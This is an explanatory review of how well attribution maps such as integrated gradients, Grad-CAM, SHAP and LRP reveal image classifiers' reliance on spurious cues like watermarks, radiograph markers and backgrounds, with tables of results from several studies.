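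Zhou and colleagues then made the bird partly predictive of the label again by keeping each original label with probability r. For a nearly perfect network, dividing credit for its accuracy by Shapley values gives the altered area at least 1.5 − r of the credit. That is all of it when r is 0.5, at least 70 per cent when r is 0.8, and at least half when r is 1. Many of the maps did not match this pattern. Even SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values, showed the expected decline with rising r only for watermarks.

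They recommend testing an attribution method before using it on a real classifier. Developers should train a classifier that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the method highlights that feature.

### Tags, stripes and blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added the control that a dry run of this kind lacks. The experiments used hand X-rays (to judge bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. In the training data, one class carried a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

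To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every cue and every class. This test gives much stronger evidence of reliance than accuracy does.

The table shows the similarity (SSIM) between maps of tagged images and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

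| Task | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age | Ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Uses the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee | Ignores it | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | Ignores it | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

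The encouraging scores for faulty networks are informative only when compared with the scores for normal ones. For bone age, IG falls from 0.67 for the faulty network to 0.46 for the normal one. For dog breeds, IG barely changes, and the plain gradient resembles the ideal map more closely when the network ignores the tag. A user who sees the tag highlighted on a dog photograph therefore learns almost nothing about whether the network relies on it.

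Stripes gave similar results to the tag. The blurred background was much harder, and none of the methods reliably showed that a network depended on it, even when the tester knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also considered a user who doesn't know about the cue and inspects only images without it. They compared the maps that faulty and normal networks produced for such images. When the cue was a tag, the SSIM was between 0.32 and 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, where it was 0.64 to 0.75. They concluded that the maps would not alert the user, and participants in their study who had not been warned of the cue did not reliably reject the faulty networks.

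The SSIM figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. By the same paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But a user with only the faulty network has nothing to compare it with, and maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much.

A map can point to a cue that isn't in the picture, if the cue always appears in the same place. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a network trained to tell cats from cars, with a small white square in the top left corner of every car picture. The network was 98 per cent accurate on test pictures with the square and 63 per cent accurate on those without it. On pictures with the square, the brightest point of the map fell inside it 96 per cent of the time for the plain gradient and 100 per cent for Grad-CAM. On pictures without it, the brightest point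 fell where the square would have been 56 and 92 per cent of the time. For a network that had never trained on the square, the figure on pictures with the square was 0 per cent for both methods.

This is a small classroom demonstration from lecture notes that an AI model largely wrote, and the cue was about as strong as possible. But it includes the right control, and the two networks look very different.

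### Networks built by hand

Even when a trained network's accuracy is perfect, it can be unclear which cues it uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, planted relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge of their pictures. A network trained on these pictures reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. The researchers therefore set a network's weights by hand instead of training it.

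Their main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels. It tests pixel values using the ReLU operation. For whole numbers, ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for i = N from the result for i = N − 1 therefore gives 1 only when x is exactly N. A pixel matches a target colour when its red, green and blue values all pass this test, and the network counts the matching pixels. The background is always the same dark grey, with all three values at 20 out of 255, and is never counted. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters equally, while the background is irrelevant.

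Zhang and colleagues scored maps on how much of the attribution fell on relevant pixels and how fully it covered them. IG and occlusion both failed their test with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour. They conclude that these methods work with the right baseline, and that research should focus on how to find one.

However, IG gives zero attribution to any pixel that matches the baseline, so the map is bound to look precise when the baseline is the background's colour. That choice was right here only because the designers already knew that the background was irrelevant. If the network had relied on the background, the same baseline would have hidden that reliance completely, so it can't be used to test whether a classifier uses the background.

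Other methods had different problems on this network. LIME's result depended on which software divided the picture into patches. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

A network with known weights can also be used to check the removal tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by their true accuracy, then by insertion and by deletion, and measured how well each test's ranking matched the true one using a rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders. The correlation was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. They then added channels that react unpredictably to any colour outside the design, to imitate how a trained network responds to unfamiliar images. The correlation fell to 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion, which means the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one.

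The obvious weakness is that no trained network works like this one, whose detectors respond to one exact shade but not to shades a single step away.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, went back to trained networks with a fuller set of controls. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent, light watermark with a logo and some text, which covered about 12 per cent of the picture. They prepared the training data in three ways:

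- **Tied to the class:** 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark.
- **Balanced:** half of each class had it.
- **Absent:** no picture had it.

For each version, they trained small convolutional networks on five splits of the data, with five random starting points per split. They measured performance as the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Networks trained with the tied watermark scored 0.92 on test pictures with the same link, but only 0.79 when the watermark was balanced. Networks trained with the balanced watermark scored 0.89 on both test sets. So only the networks trained with the tied watermark relied on it to tell the classes apart.

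Next they took every test picture with and without the watermark and made maps with five methods. These were IG, Gradient SHAP (a close relative of expected gradients), two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and deconvolution, an early relative of the plain gradient. For each map they divided the average attribution of a watermark pixel by the average over the whole picture, ignoring signs. A value of 2 means that watermark pixels got twice as much as the average pixel. These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark:

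| Watermark in training | Deconvolution | IG | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the class | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Absent | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

The highest values belong to networks that were trained without the watermark. The first row should stand out if the maps mainly reflected what the networks had learned about cats and dogs. An edge filter, which doesn't use any network, scored 1.79 on the same pictures. Without the watermark, nearly all the values were close to 1.

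The watermark's presence in the test picture explained between 45 per cent (deconvolution) and 67 per cent (LRP-ε) of the variation in its relative importance. Whether it had been tied to the class or balanced in training explained 2 or 3 per cent. Watermarks in random positions gave similar results. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mostly on how much a structure stands out in the picture (its salience), and that earlier successes may be partly due to cues that happened to be both informative and conspicuous.

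### The role of the black baseline

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour coding reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures were the same, and the new networks were just as accurate. But for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area instead of raising it. The same happened with IG for networks trained with watermarks, while networks trained without them showed no visible change. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

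They read this as a sign that the first three methods follow raw pixel values. The baseline is a more specific explanation. Pixel values ran from 0 (black) to 1. The researchers gave Gradient SHAP a baseline of zero and left IG at its software's default, which is also zero, and LRP-ε has a zero baseline built in. Reversing the colours therefore turned a black baseline into a white one, as in the earlier linear example.

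The watermark turns a pixel value x into 1 − w(1 − x), with w between 0.2 and 0.4. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.8 to 0.9, which increases its distance from black by 60 to 80 per cent and reduces its distance from white by the same percentage. If the slopes stayed the same, IG would change by those amounts. In the balanced networks, adding the watermark to cat pictures raised its relative importance under IG by 67 per cent, from 1.03 to 1.72. The close match is partly luck, since slopes change too and few pixels are exactly mid-grey, but it suggests that the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) can account for most of the rise.

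In a second experiment with similar results, Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles. As before, they tied the lightness of whole pictures to the class, balanced the changes across classes, or left the lightness alone. Every method except deconvolution gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of the training, because brighter pictures are farther from a lightness of zero. Deconvolution gave lightness extra importance only when it was tied to the class, and then in both darkened and brightened pictures, as a faithful method should.

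For three of the five methods, the watermark result therefore depends largely on the black baseline. The problem still matters in practice, because black is the usual default and people will keep using it. But the finding may not apply to noise baselines, or to methods that never multiply by the pixel's value, such as the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, the two methods that clearly separated Birchfield's networks.

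### Objections to the watermark study

Ignoring the signs may have discarded the most useful information. A watermark tied to dogs should raise the "dog" score in nearly every picture. In a balanced network, its pixels may push the score in both directions and largely cancel out. Contributions of +3 and −3 sum to 0, but to 6 if their signs are ignored. A signed total over the watermark might well have separated the two groups. However, many published maps are unsigned, so the study does test what people usually look at.

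The 3 per cent figure also understates the gap between tied and balanced training, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the difference between those two groups accounts for most of the variation. For cat pictures that all have the watermark, the published averages and standard errors imply that the watermark's link to the class explains roughly 11 per cent of the variation for IG and 19 per cent for LRP-αβ. These shares are still too small for a person to tell from one map which kind of training the network had.

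A map that highlights a watermark the network never saw in training is not obviously wrong. Networks trained without the watermark scored 0.90 on clean test pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had it. The watermark was affecting their predictions, and a faithful map should mark whatever affects the output. Calling this a failure assumes that a feature is important only if the network learned to associate it with the label, which none of the five methods measures.

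The cue was also fairly weak, since one dog in five lacked it and one cat in five had it. The study covers one type of small network and leaves out the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME.

LRP-αβ, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, performed better than the other methods. It showed the widest gap between tied and balanced training (2.11 against 1.77) and kept highlighting the watermark when the colours were reversed. Clark and colleagues used the same settings as the researchers who found a watermark in photographs of horses, so that discovery is not simply a product of a black baseline. But the LRP-αβ value was highest, at 3.18, for networks that had never trained on the watermark. A bright watermark on such a map is therefore a reason to test the network, but doesn't show that the network relies on the watermark.

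### Suppressors

A network can use a watermark without treating it as evidence for either class. Let y be the label, 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let s be noise unrelated to the label. A model receives two inputs, u = y + s and v = s. The best model is u − v, which equals y exactly. It gives v a weight of −1, the same size as u's weight, although v carries no information about the animal. An input like v, which the model uses only to cancel the noise in another input, is called a suppressor.

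For a dog with s = 3, the inputs u and v are 4 and 3. IG with a zero baseline attributes 4 to u and −3 to v, so v gets 43 per cent of the attribution on an unsigned map.

Clark and colleagues regard this as a false alarm, because they hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. But the model uses v. For a cat with s = 3, the inputs are 2 and 3, and the output is −1, which is correct. Replacing v with zero changes the output to 2, and the model misclassifies the cat as a dog. The map is therefore faithful to the model, and it misleads only a reader who takes attribution to mean that v predicts the label.

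Someone looking for spurious features could see the same attribution map from two networks that use watermarks differently. One network takes watermarks as evidence for "dog", and retraining it to ignore them would make it more reliable. The other may need the pixels of a watermark that lies across an animal to work out what is underneath. The watermark then acts as a suppressor, and retraining the network to ignore it would make it worse.

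A test that doesn't rely on the attribution map can distinguish the two cases. Clark and colleagues point to earlier work that combines a model with a simple statistical test of whether each feature on its own is associated with the label. In the example, v would fail that test and u would pass.

Suppression probably doesn't explain the watermark results themselves, though. If it did, watermarks should have had more importance in networks trained with balanced watermarks than in networks trained without any, but they had less.

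### Comparing maps across models

Every network that receives a picture receives the same conspicuous features, so comparing several networks on the same pictures should remove part of the problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method, called OSCAR, which uses three networks. The first is the network under test, which might, for example, judge hair colour partly by gender. The second does the same task but was trained on data in which gender and hair colour are balanced. The third predicts gender.

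OSCAR divides each map into regions, ranks them by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over all test pictures. It then measures how closely the tested network's ranking agrees with the gender network's, after removing what both share with the balanced network. A high value of this partial correlation suggests that the tested network relies on the same regions as the gender network, for reasons that the task doesn't explain.

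Achara and colleagues tried this with three pairs of attributes: hair colour and gender in face photographs, fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. They mostly used Grad-CAM. For faces and X-rays, the biased training sets had 10,000 images, with 25 exceptions to the pattern in each direction. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 across all three datasets. As they added exceptions, the values fell to around zero for X-rays and below zero for faces.

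The comparison also detects a difference that examining a network's internal features misses. For faces, a simple classifier could predict gender from a ResNet-50's internal features almost equally well whether the network was trained on biased or balanced data (0.98 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance). But the network trained on balanced data was much more accurate on the groups that the biased one got wrong.

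The significance test for these correlations probably overstates the evidence, because it shuffles regions as if they were independent. On a ResNet-50 with pictures of this size, Grad-CAM produces only 7 by 7 cells, and the software stretches them over a larger number of regions, so neighbouring regions have similar ranks almost automatically. OSCAR needs images that line up with one another, labels for the suspected attribute, and two extra networks. It can show that a network tends to rely on an attribute over a whole dataset, but not that it did so in a particular picture.

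The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Achara and colleagues used the regions that OSCAR had identified to reweight a network's internal features, without retraining it. On faces, the ResNet-50's accuracy for its worst group rose from 21 to 75 per cent, but it stayed at 21 per cent on average when they moved the same weights to the wrong places, so the regions did matter to the errors. On chest X-rays, where the cues seem to be spread over the whole picture, the worst group's accuracy rose only from 26 to 30 per cent, and with a second type of network it fell slightly.

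## Background reliance in classifiers trained on ordinary data

Researchers know in advance what a faithful map should highlight if they planted a cue, but not if the classifier was trained on ordinary photographs. A bright patch on the background may then reflect what the classifier relies on, the choice of baseline or just a conspicuous object. To find out, researchers usually change the background and see whether the prediction changes too.

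### The watermark on the horse pictures

The best-known discovery from attribution maps is a watermark naming the picture's source, which had gone unnoticed on about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes a picture by statistics of its small patches. Both recognised horses very accurately. The network's layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained the watermark.

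Two edits confirmed what the map suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector prediction from "car" to "horse". The second edit is more convincing because removing part of a picture can disturb a classifier for many reasons, but adding a tag is unlikely to change "car" to "horse" unless the classifier has learned to associate the tag with horses.

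So the neural network was not the classifier that relied on the watermark. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) later applied a Bayesian version of LRP to another network, a VGG16 trained on the same dataset. The map for a horse picture highlighted the watermark, and the paper presents this as confirmation that the VGG16 relies on it too. Supporting that conclusion requires the same edits, because LRP can also highlight a watermark that a network never saw in training, as the experiment with cats and dogs showed.

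Lapuschkin and colleagues also wanted to avoid inspecting thousands of maps by hand. Their method, SpRAy, groups similar maps so that a person can look at one group at a time. It found four groups of horse pictures for the Fisher vector classifier: two with the tag (in portrait and landscape format), one with a horse and rider, and one with hurdles and other riding equipment.

SpRAy also revealed that the deep network had learned to use border padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and changing it had a strong effect on the output. People had already looked through maps for all 20 classes one by one without spotting this, even though the evidence was there.

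### Markers in chest radiographs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest radiographs. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so a network could predict the label from any systematic difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive radiographs from publications and websites, and a pool of 112,120 from a single American hospital as negatives.

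They made maps with expected gradients and used COVID-negative training images as baselines, so each map showed how a radiograph differed from negative ones. For several radiographs, they repeated this with baselines from another dataset and got similar maps. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm.

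To test the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative radiograph. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied the odds for the negative image by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to the published p-values, none of these had as large an effect on the positive image, and only about four did on the negative one.

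This test is particularly clean because it replaces one real marker with another, so it avoids having to decide what a missing pixel should look like. Its main limitation is that the figures describe one pair of images. A similar test confirmed that shoulder position mattered. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the log odds by 6.57, again more than nearly all random patches did.

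The networks also lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from Spanish hospitals. But even good performance on outside data would not rule out reliance on cues such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, because networks could recognise these in new hospitals too.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes attribution maps that highlight the lower lungs but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. It says only that the wires, tubes and annotations "possibly" represent shortcuts, which seems suitably cautious for evidence from maps alone.

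### Swapping the background

Both cases began with an attribution map, but background reliance can also be measured without one. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted 370 ImageNet classes into nine groups, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and called the result ImageNet-9. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. The new background comes from a picture of the same group in the version called Mixed-Same, and from a random group in Mixed-Rand. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much a network depends on a suitable background.

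Mixed-Same serves as a control because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2 per cent of the original pictures, 82.3 per cent of Mixed-Same and 76.3 per cent of Mixed-Rand. Unsuitable backgrounds therefore account for only 6 points of the roughly 20-point drop from the originals to Mixed-Rand.

Across the networks in the study, the gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine groups. Adhikari and Mopuri (2024), in *Lost in Context*, later ran the same comparison on 3,602 of the pictures and included a vision transformer (ViT). These are their accuracies in per cent, with the gap calculated from them:

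| Network | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 5.8 |
| ResNet50, trained on the nine groups only | 90.7 | 76.2 | 14.5 |
| ResNet101 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 5.3 |
| EfficientNet | 86.2 | 76.8 | 9.4 |
| ViT | 89.3 | 83.7 | 5.6 |

Training data mattered more here than network type. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more images explained much of the difference.

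The most quoted figure from *Noise or Signal* is that a well-chosen background could make a network misclassify 87.5 per cent of objects. This is a worst case, because an object counts if even one background from a large collection causes an error. *Noise or Signal* also estimates that networks need the background to classify about 35 per cent of pictures correctly. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every picture that a network gets right in the original and wrong in Mixed-Rand, where the object is pasted onto a background from a random class. Some of those pictures were spoiled by the cutting and pasting.

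More accurate networks were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but also lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same pattern in 32 networks, some trained on up to a billion images. A network can therefore use the background without depending on it heavily, if it can also recognise the object.

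Removing an object from an image can still leave a clue to its class. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained only on objects against a black background correctly classified about 23 per cent of images with the object removed, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. They attribute this to the size of the box around the missing object. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), which studies radar images, controls for such clues with a network that receives only the locations of the masked pixels.

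Researchers still use the ImageNet-9 background swaps. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand pictures of the same object, then repeats the comparison with a neutral background to check that the result doesn't depend on the particular replacement background.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

Adding noise to part of a picture can test background reliance without cutting and pasting. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) built RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with an outline of every object. They added random noise to either the object or the background in about 5,000 test pictures and measured the accuracy each time, using seven strengths of noise and ten random draws per strength.

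Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), divides the difference between the two accuracies by the largest difference possible for their average:

RFS = (accuracy with noisy background − accuracy with noisy object) ÷ (2 × the smaller of the average accuracy and 1 − the average accuracy)

A network that scores 0.9 with a noisy background and 0.7 with a noisy object has an average score of 0.8. The largest possible gap around that average is 0.4 (from 0.6 to 1), so the RFS is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. If the scores were 0.6 and 0.4, the gap would still be 0.2, but the RFS would be only 0.2. A negative RFS means that noise in the background lowers the score more than noise on the object does.

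Most networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise in the background, though the degree varied widely. ResNets trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training) had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise got stronger. Relative sensitivity also varied a lot by class, and for ships, background noise often did more harm than noise on the object.

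Moayeri and colleagues then checked whether Grad-CAM maps showed the same differences. The average overlap between the highlighted area and the object was similar across networks, even though their RFS differed greatly. The maps would therefore have been little help in choosing the network that relied least on backgrounds.

RFS is an imperfect measure because background noise can disrupt a network even if it gets no useful evidence from the background, as scattered black dots did in the deletion tests. A simpler problem is that larger areas receive more noise in total, but repeating the analysis with the total held equal ruled this out.

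The maps were more useful for finding individual examples. Moayeri and colleagues sorted pictures by how little the highlights concentrated on the object, and found ships with highlighted water and birds with highlighted branches and feeders.

### Searching ImageNet for spurious features

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) turned this kind of search into a procedure that involves people and corruption tests. The procedure examines features in a network's second-to-last layer, each of which responds to some visual pattern.

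1. For each class, the procedure picks the five features that contribute most to the logit. A feature's contribution is its average value times its weight in the last layer.
2. Five workers look at the five pictures that activate the feature most, with heatmaps and versions of the pictures that exaggerate the pattern. They decide whether it belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background.
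3. The procedure extends the majority's answer to the 65 training pictures of that class with the strongest response, and uses the heatmaps to mark the area.
4. The researchers add noise to the marked areas and measure how much accuracy falls.

The first step applies gradient times input to the last layer, with a baseline of zero. A feature that matters because it is absent therefore can't appear on the list.

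Singla and Feizi applied this method to 232 classes. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". These proportions may not hold for the rest of ImageNet, because the researchers chose classes with especially high or low accuracy. In a second study, the heatmaps for each spurious feature were checked again, and for 152 of the 160, a majority of workers agreed that they still showed the same pattern in the weakest of the 65 pictures.

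The clearest example is "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4 per cent of the drake pictures correctly. Slight noise on any of the spurious areas, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. The features used in the search came from a different network, so this result confirms the search in a second one.

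The broader results are less clear. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature did at least 20 per cent more harm than noise on some core feature (one that belongs to the object), but this comparison can be between the most important spurious feature and the least important core one. Singla and Feizi also found that accuracy in four networks fell about equally whether the noise covered spurious or core areas, and concluded that the networks do not distinguish between them. However, they tested each feature on the pictures where it was strongest. Testing a network on pictures of drakes surrounded by water, for example, gives little information about how it handles a drake on grass.

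### Predictions that follow the background

Adhikari and Mopuri give an example in which a ResNet50's predictions for a picture of a sofa described the surroundings, such as "lakeside" and "coast". The Grad-CAM map for the top prediction nevertheless highlighted the sofa rather than the background.

They then produced maps with five attribution methods and measured what share of each map's total attribution fell outside the object. Changing the background lowered the ResNet50's accuracy by an average of 10 points, but the background's share of the attribution stayed fairly stable. They conclude that the methods do not reliably show when a background is irrelevant.

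This conclusion goes too far for correctly classified pictures. If a network still gets a picture right after its background changes, the background probably mattered little, so its share should stay stable in a faithful map. For misclassified pictures, the background's share was about 20 per cent higher, which suggests that the maps did respond to some extent.

The maps also correctly ranked two of the networks by their reliance on the background. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients, assigned more than 60 per cent of the attribution to the background in the ResNet50 trained on the nine groups, and less than 40 per cent in the one trained on ImageNet. The first network had the larger accuracy gap in the table above (14.5 points against 5.8). So the background's share of the attribution can reflect a large difference in reliance, at least between networks of the same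 design.

When the researchers replaced the background with black, it still received more than 30 per cent of the attribution, and noise or average colours gave similar results. They regard this as an error because these backgrounds contain no information, but the black background did reduce the network's accuracy from 95.9 to 88.1 per cent. Some of the attribution may also come from enlarged Grad-CAM cells that extend past the edge of the object. Whatever the cause, a background share of 30 per cent does not show that the network recognises the scene.

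### Traffic signs and the healthy classifier

People often treat attribution on the object as a sign of a good classifier. For example, the Grad-CAM maps for strong networks in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) highlight the digits, shapes and symbols on the signs.

*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with computer-generated pictures of 82 German traffic signs. Three of the six datasets showed each sign in its most likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town, and the other three used random surroundings. The datasets also differed in how much the camera angle varied.

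They trained two sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and an older ResNet50. For each map they calculated the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign. These are the results for frontal views, with maps and accuracies for networks at the end of training:

| Network | Training surroundings | Share on sign, SHAP | Share on sign, Grad-CAM | Accuracy, likely surroundings | Accuracy, random surroundings |
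|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Random | 0.659 | 0.547 | 99.88% | 99.83% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Likely | 0.633 | 0.587 | 99.89% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Random | 0.637 | 0.815 | 99.85% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Likely | 0.619 | 0.687 | 99.86% | 99.75% |
| ResNet50 | Random | 0.742 | 0.919 | 99.81% | 99.77% |
| ResNet50 | Likely | 0.731 | 0.904 | 99.83% | 99.74% |

In the SHAP columns, networks trained with likely surroundings put slightly less attribution on the sign, as expected. But even when the surroundings were random in training, and so could not help identify the sign, about a third of the attribution in the ConvNeXt networks fell outside it. Smaller patches reduced the share on the sign further.

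The choice of attribution method affected the share of attribution on the sign much more than the training surroundings did. For ConvNeXt-Tiny trained with random surroundings, that share was 0.637 with SHAP and 0.815 with Grad-CAM. For ConvNeXt-Small, Grad-CAM reversed the expected order. The ResNet50's maps looked best with both methods, but it was no more accurate than the ConvNeXt networks and usually slightly less accurate.

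Sielemann and colleagues think networks use pixels outside a sign partly to detect its shape, because an outline is visible only against a background. When they trained networks on signs of a single shape, the share of attribution on the sign rose by 0.027 to 0.080, more than the largest effect of the surroundings under SHAP (0.026). This supports their explanation, but these networks also learned only 25 classes instead of 82, which could have changed the maps too.

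The study provides less evidence about harm to accuracy, because the task was so easy. Testing ConvNeXt-Small with random rather than likely surroundings lowered its accuracy by 0.09 percentage points, or roughly 44 of 49,200 test pictures. A network trained with random surroundings lost 0.05 points in the same comparison, so only about 0.04 points, or roughly 20 pictures, can be attributed to what the first network had learned about surroundings.

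### Why attribution and reliance can differ

A classifier relies on the background if changing the background would change its predictions. Attribution on the background is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, even when the map is perfectly faithful to the logit it explains. Two tiny classifiers that choose between "ship" and "car" show why. In both, h is 1 if the picture shows a hull, and w is 1 if it shows water. The example picture shows both, and the map is integrated gradients (IG) for the ship logit with a baseline of zero.

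| Classifier | Ship logit | Car logit | Attribution on water | Prediction without water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2h + 3w | 3w | 3 of 5 points | Ship |
| Second | 2h | 3 − 3w | 0 of 2 points | Car |

In the first classifier, water raises both logits equally, so it never affects the decision, although it gets 60 per cent of the attribution. In the second, water lowers the car logit without affecting the ship logit. The map shows no attribution on the water, yet without the water the classifier labels the ship a car.

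Mapping the difference between the two logits would give the right answer in both cases. It wouldn't help when the baseline matches the background, though, and the map could still highlight the background along an object's outline, which the classifier may need to recognise the object's shape.

### When the background is useful

Even confirmed reliance on the background isn't always a fault. German traffic rules determine where wildlife warning signs stand, so the link between these signs and the countryside behind them holds wherever those rules apply. A strict definition would still make the countryside a spurious feature, because it is not part of the sign. In every comparison by Sielemann and colleagues, networks trained with likely surroundings did slightly better on pictures with likely surroundings. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use the background, especially when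 an object is blurred or distorted.

Reducing a classifier's reliance on backgrounds can lower its accuracy on ordinary pictures. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose by 17.3 points, but its accuracy on the original pictures fell. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on where people will use the classifier. One hospital's style of marker is not a useful clue at the next hospital, but water will remain a reasonable clue for ships in most photographs. That clue will fail for a ship in dry dock, and an attribution map doesn't show how often such cases will occur.

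## Explaining a misclassified image

When a classifier labels a photograph correctly, the predicted class is the true class, so a user has one obvious class to explain. When it mislabels a photograph, the user can explain the predicted class, the true class, or the difference between their scores. The ship and car classifiers in the previous section showed that a map of one class can be perfectly faithful and still fail to show why the classifier chose one class over the other.

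### Which class to explain

Most people compute the map for the predicted class. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) defends this choice partly because users often have only the prediction and not the correct label. In its example, a ResNet-18 misclassifies a tiger shark as a hammerhead. The Grad-CAM map for "hammerhead" highlights the tail, while the maps for correctly classified sharks cover the whole body. This is a useful hint about the error, but the tail may have counted just as much towards "tiger shark".

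A map for the true class shows what evidence the network found for the right answer, even though it wasn't enough. It often looks much like the map for the predicted class. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which identifies trees in Bangladesh from photographs of their bark, found that the two maps highlighted the same patch of bark when the network made a mistake. It concludes that the network used the right part of the image but could not tell the species apart. The probabilities fit this conclusion, since across all 88 errors the predicted species averaged 0.55 and the true species 0.20, and the true species ranked second about three quarters of the time. The maps add little support, because coarse maps for two similar species would probably overlap whatever caused the error.

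In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured this overlap on ImageNet photographs. They made maps for each network's two most probable classes, kept the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in each, and tested whether the typical overlap was below half. Grad-CAM passed this test on only one of four networks, a DenseNet-201, and failed on that network when they took the map from a different layer. On a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, the p-values were so close to 1 that the typical overlap was almost certainly above half.

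A large overlap between the maps for a network's top two classes is not necessarily a failure of the method, although they regard it as one. The top two classes are often similar, and the evidence for two breeds of dog should be on the dog in both maps. But a user who wants to know why one breed scored higher than the other will learn little from two maps that highlight the same dog. Their photographs were also all correctly classified.

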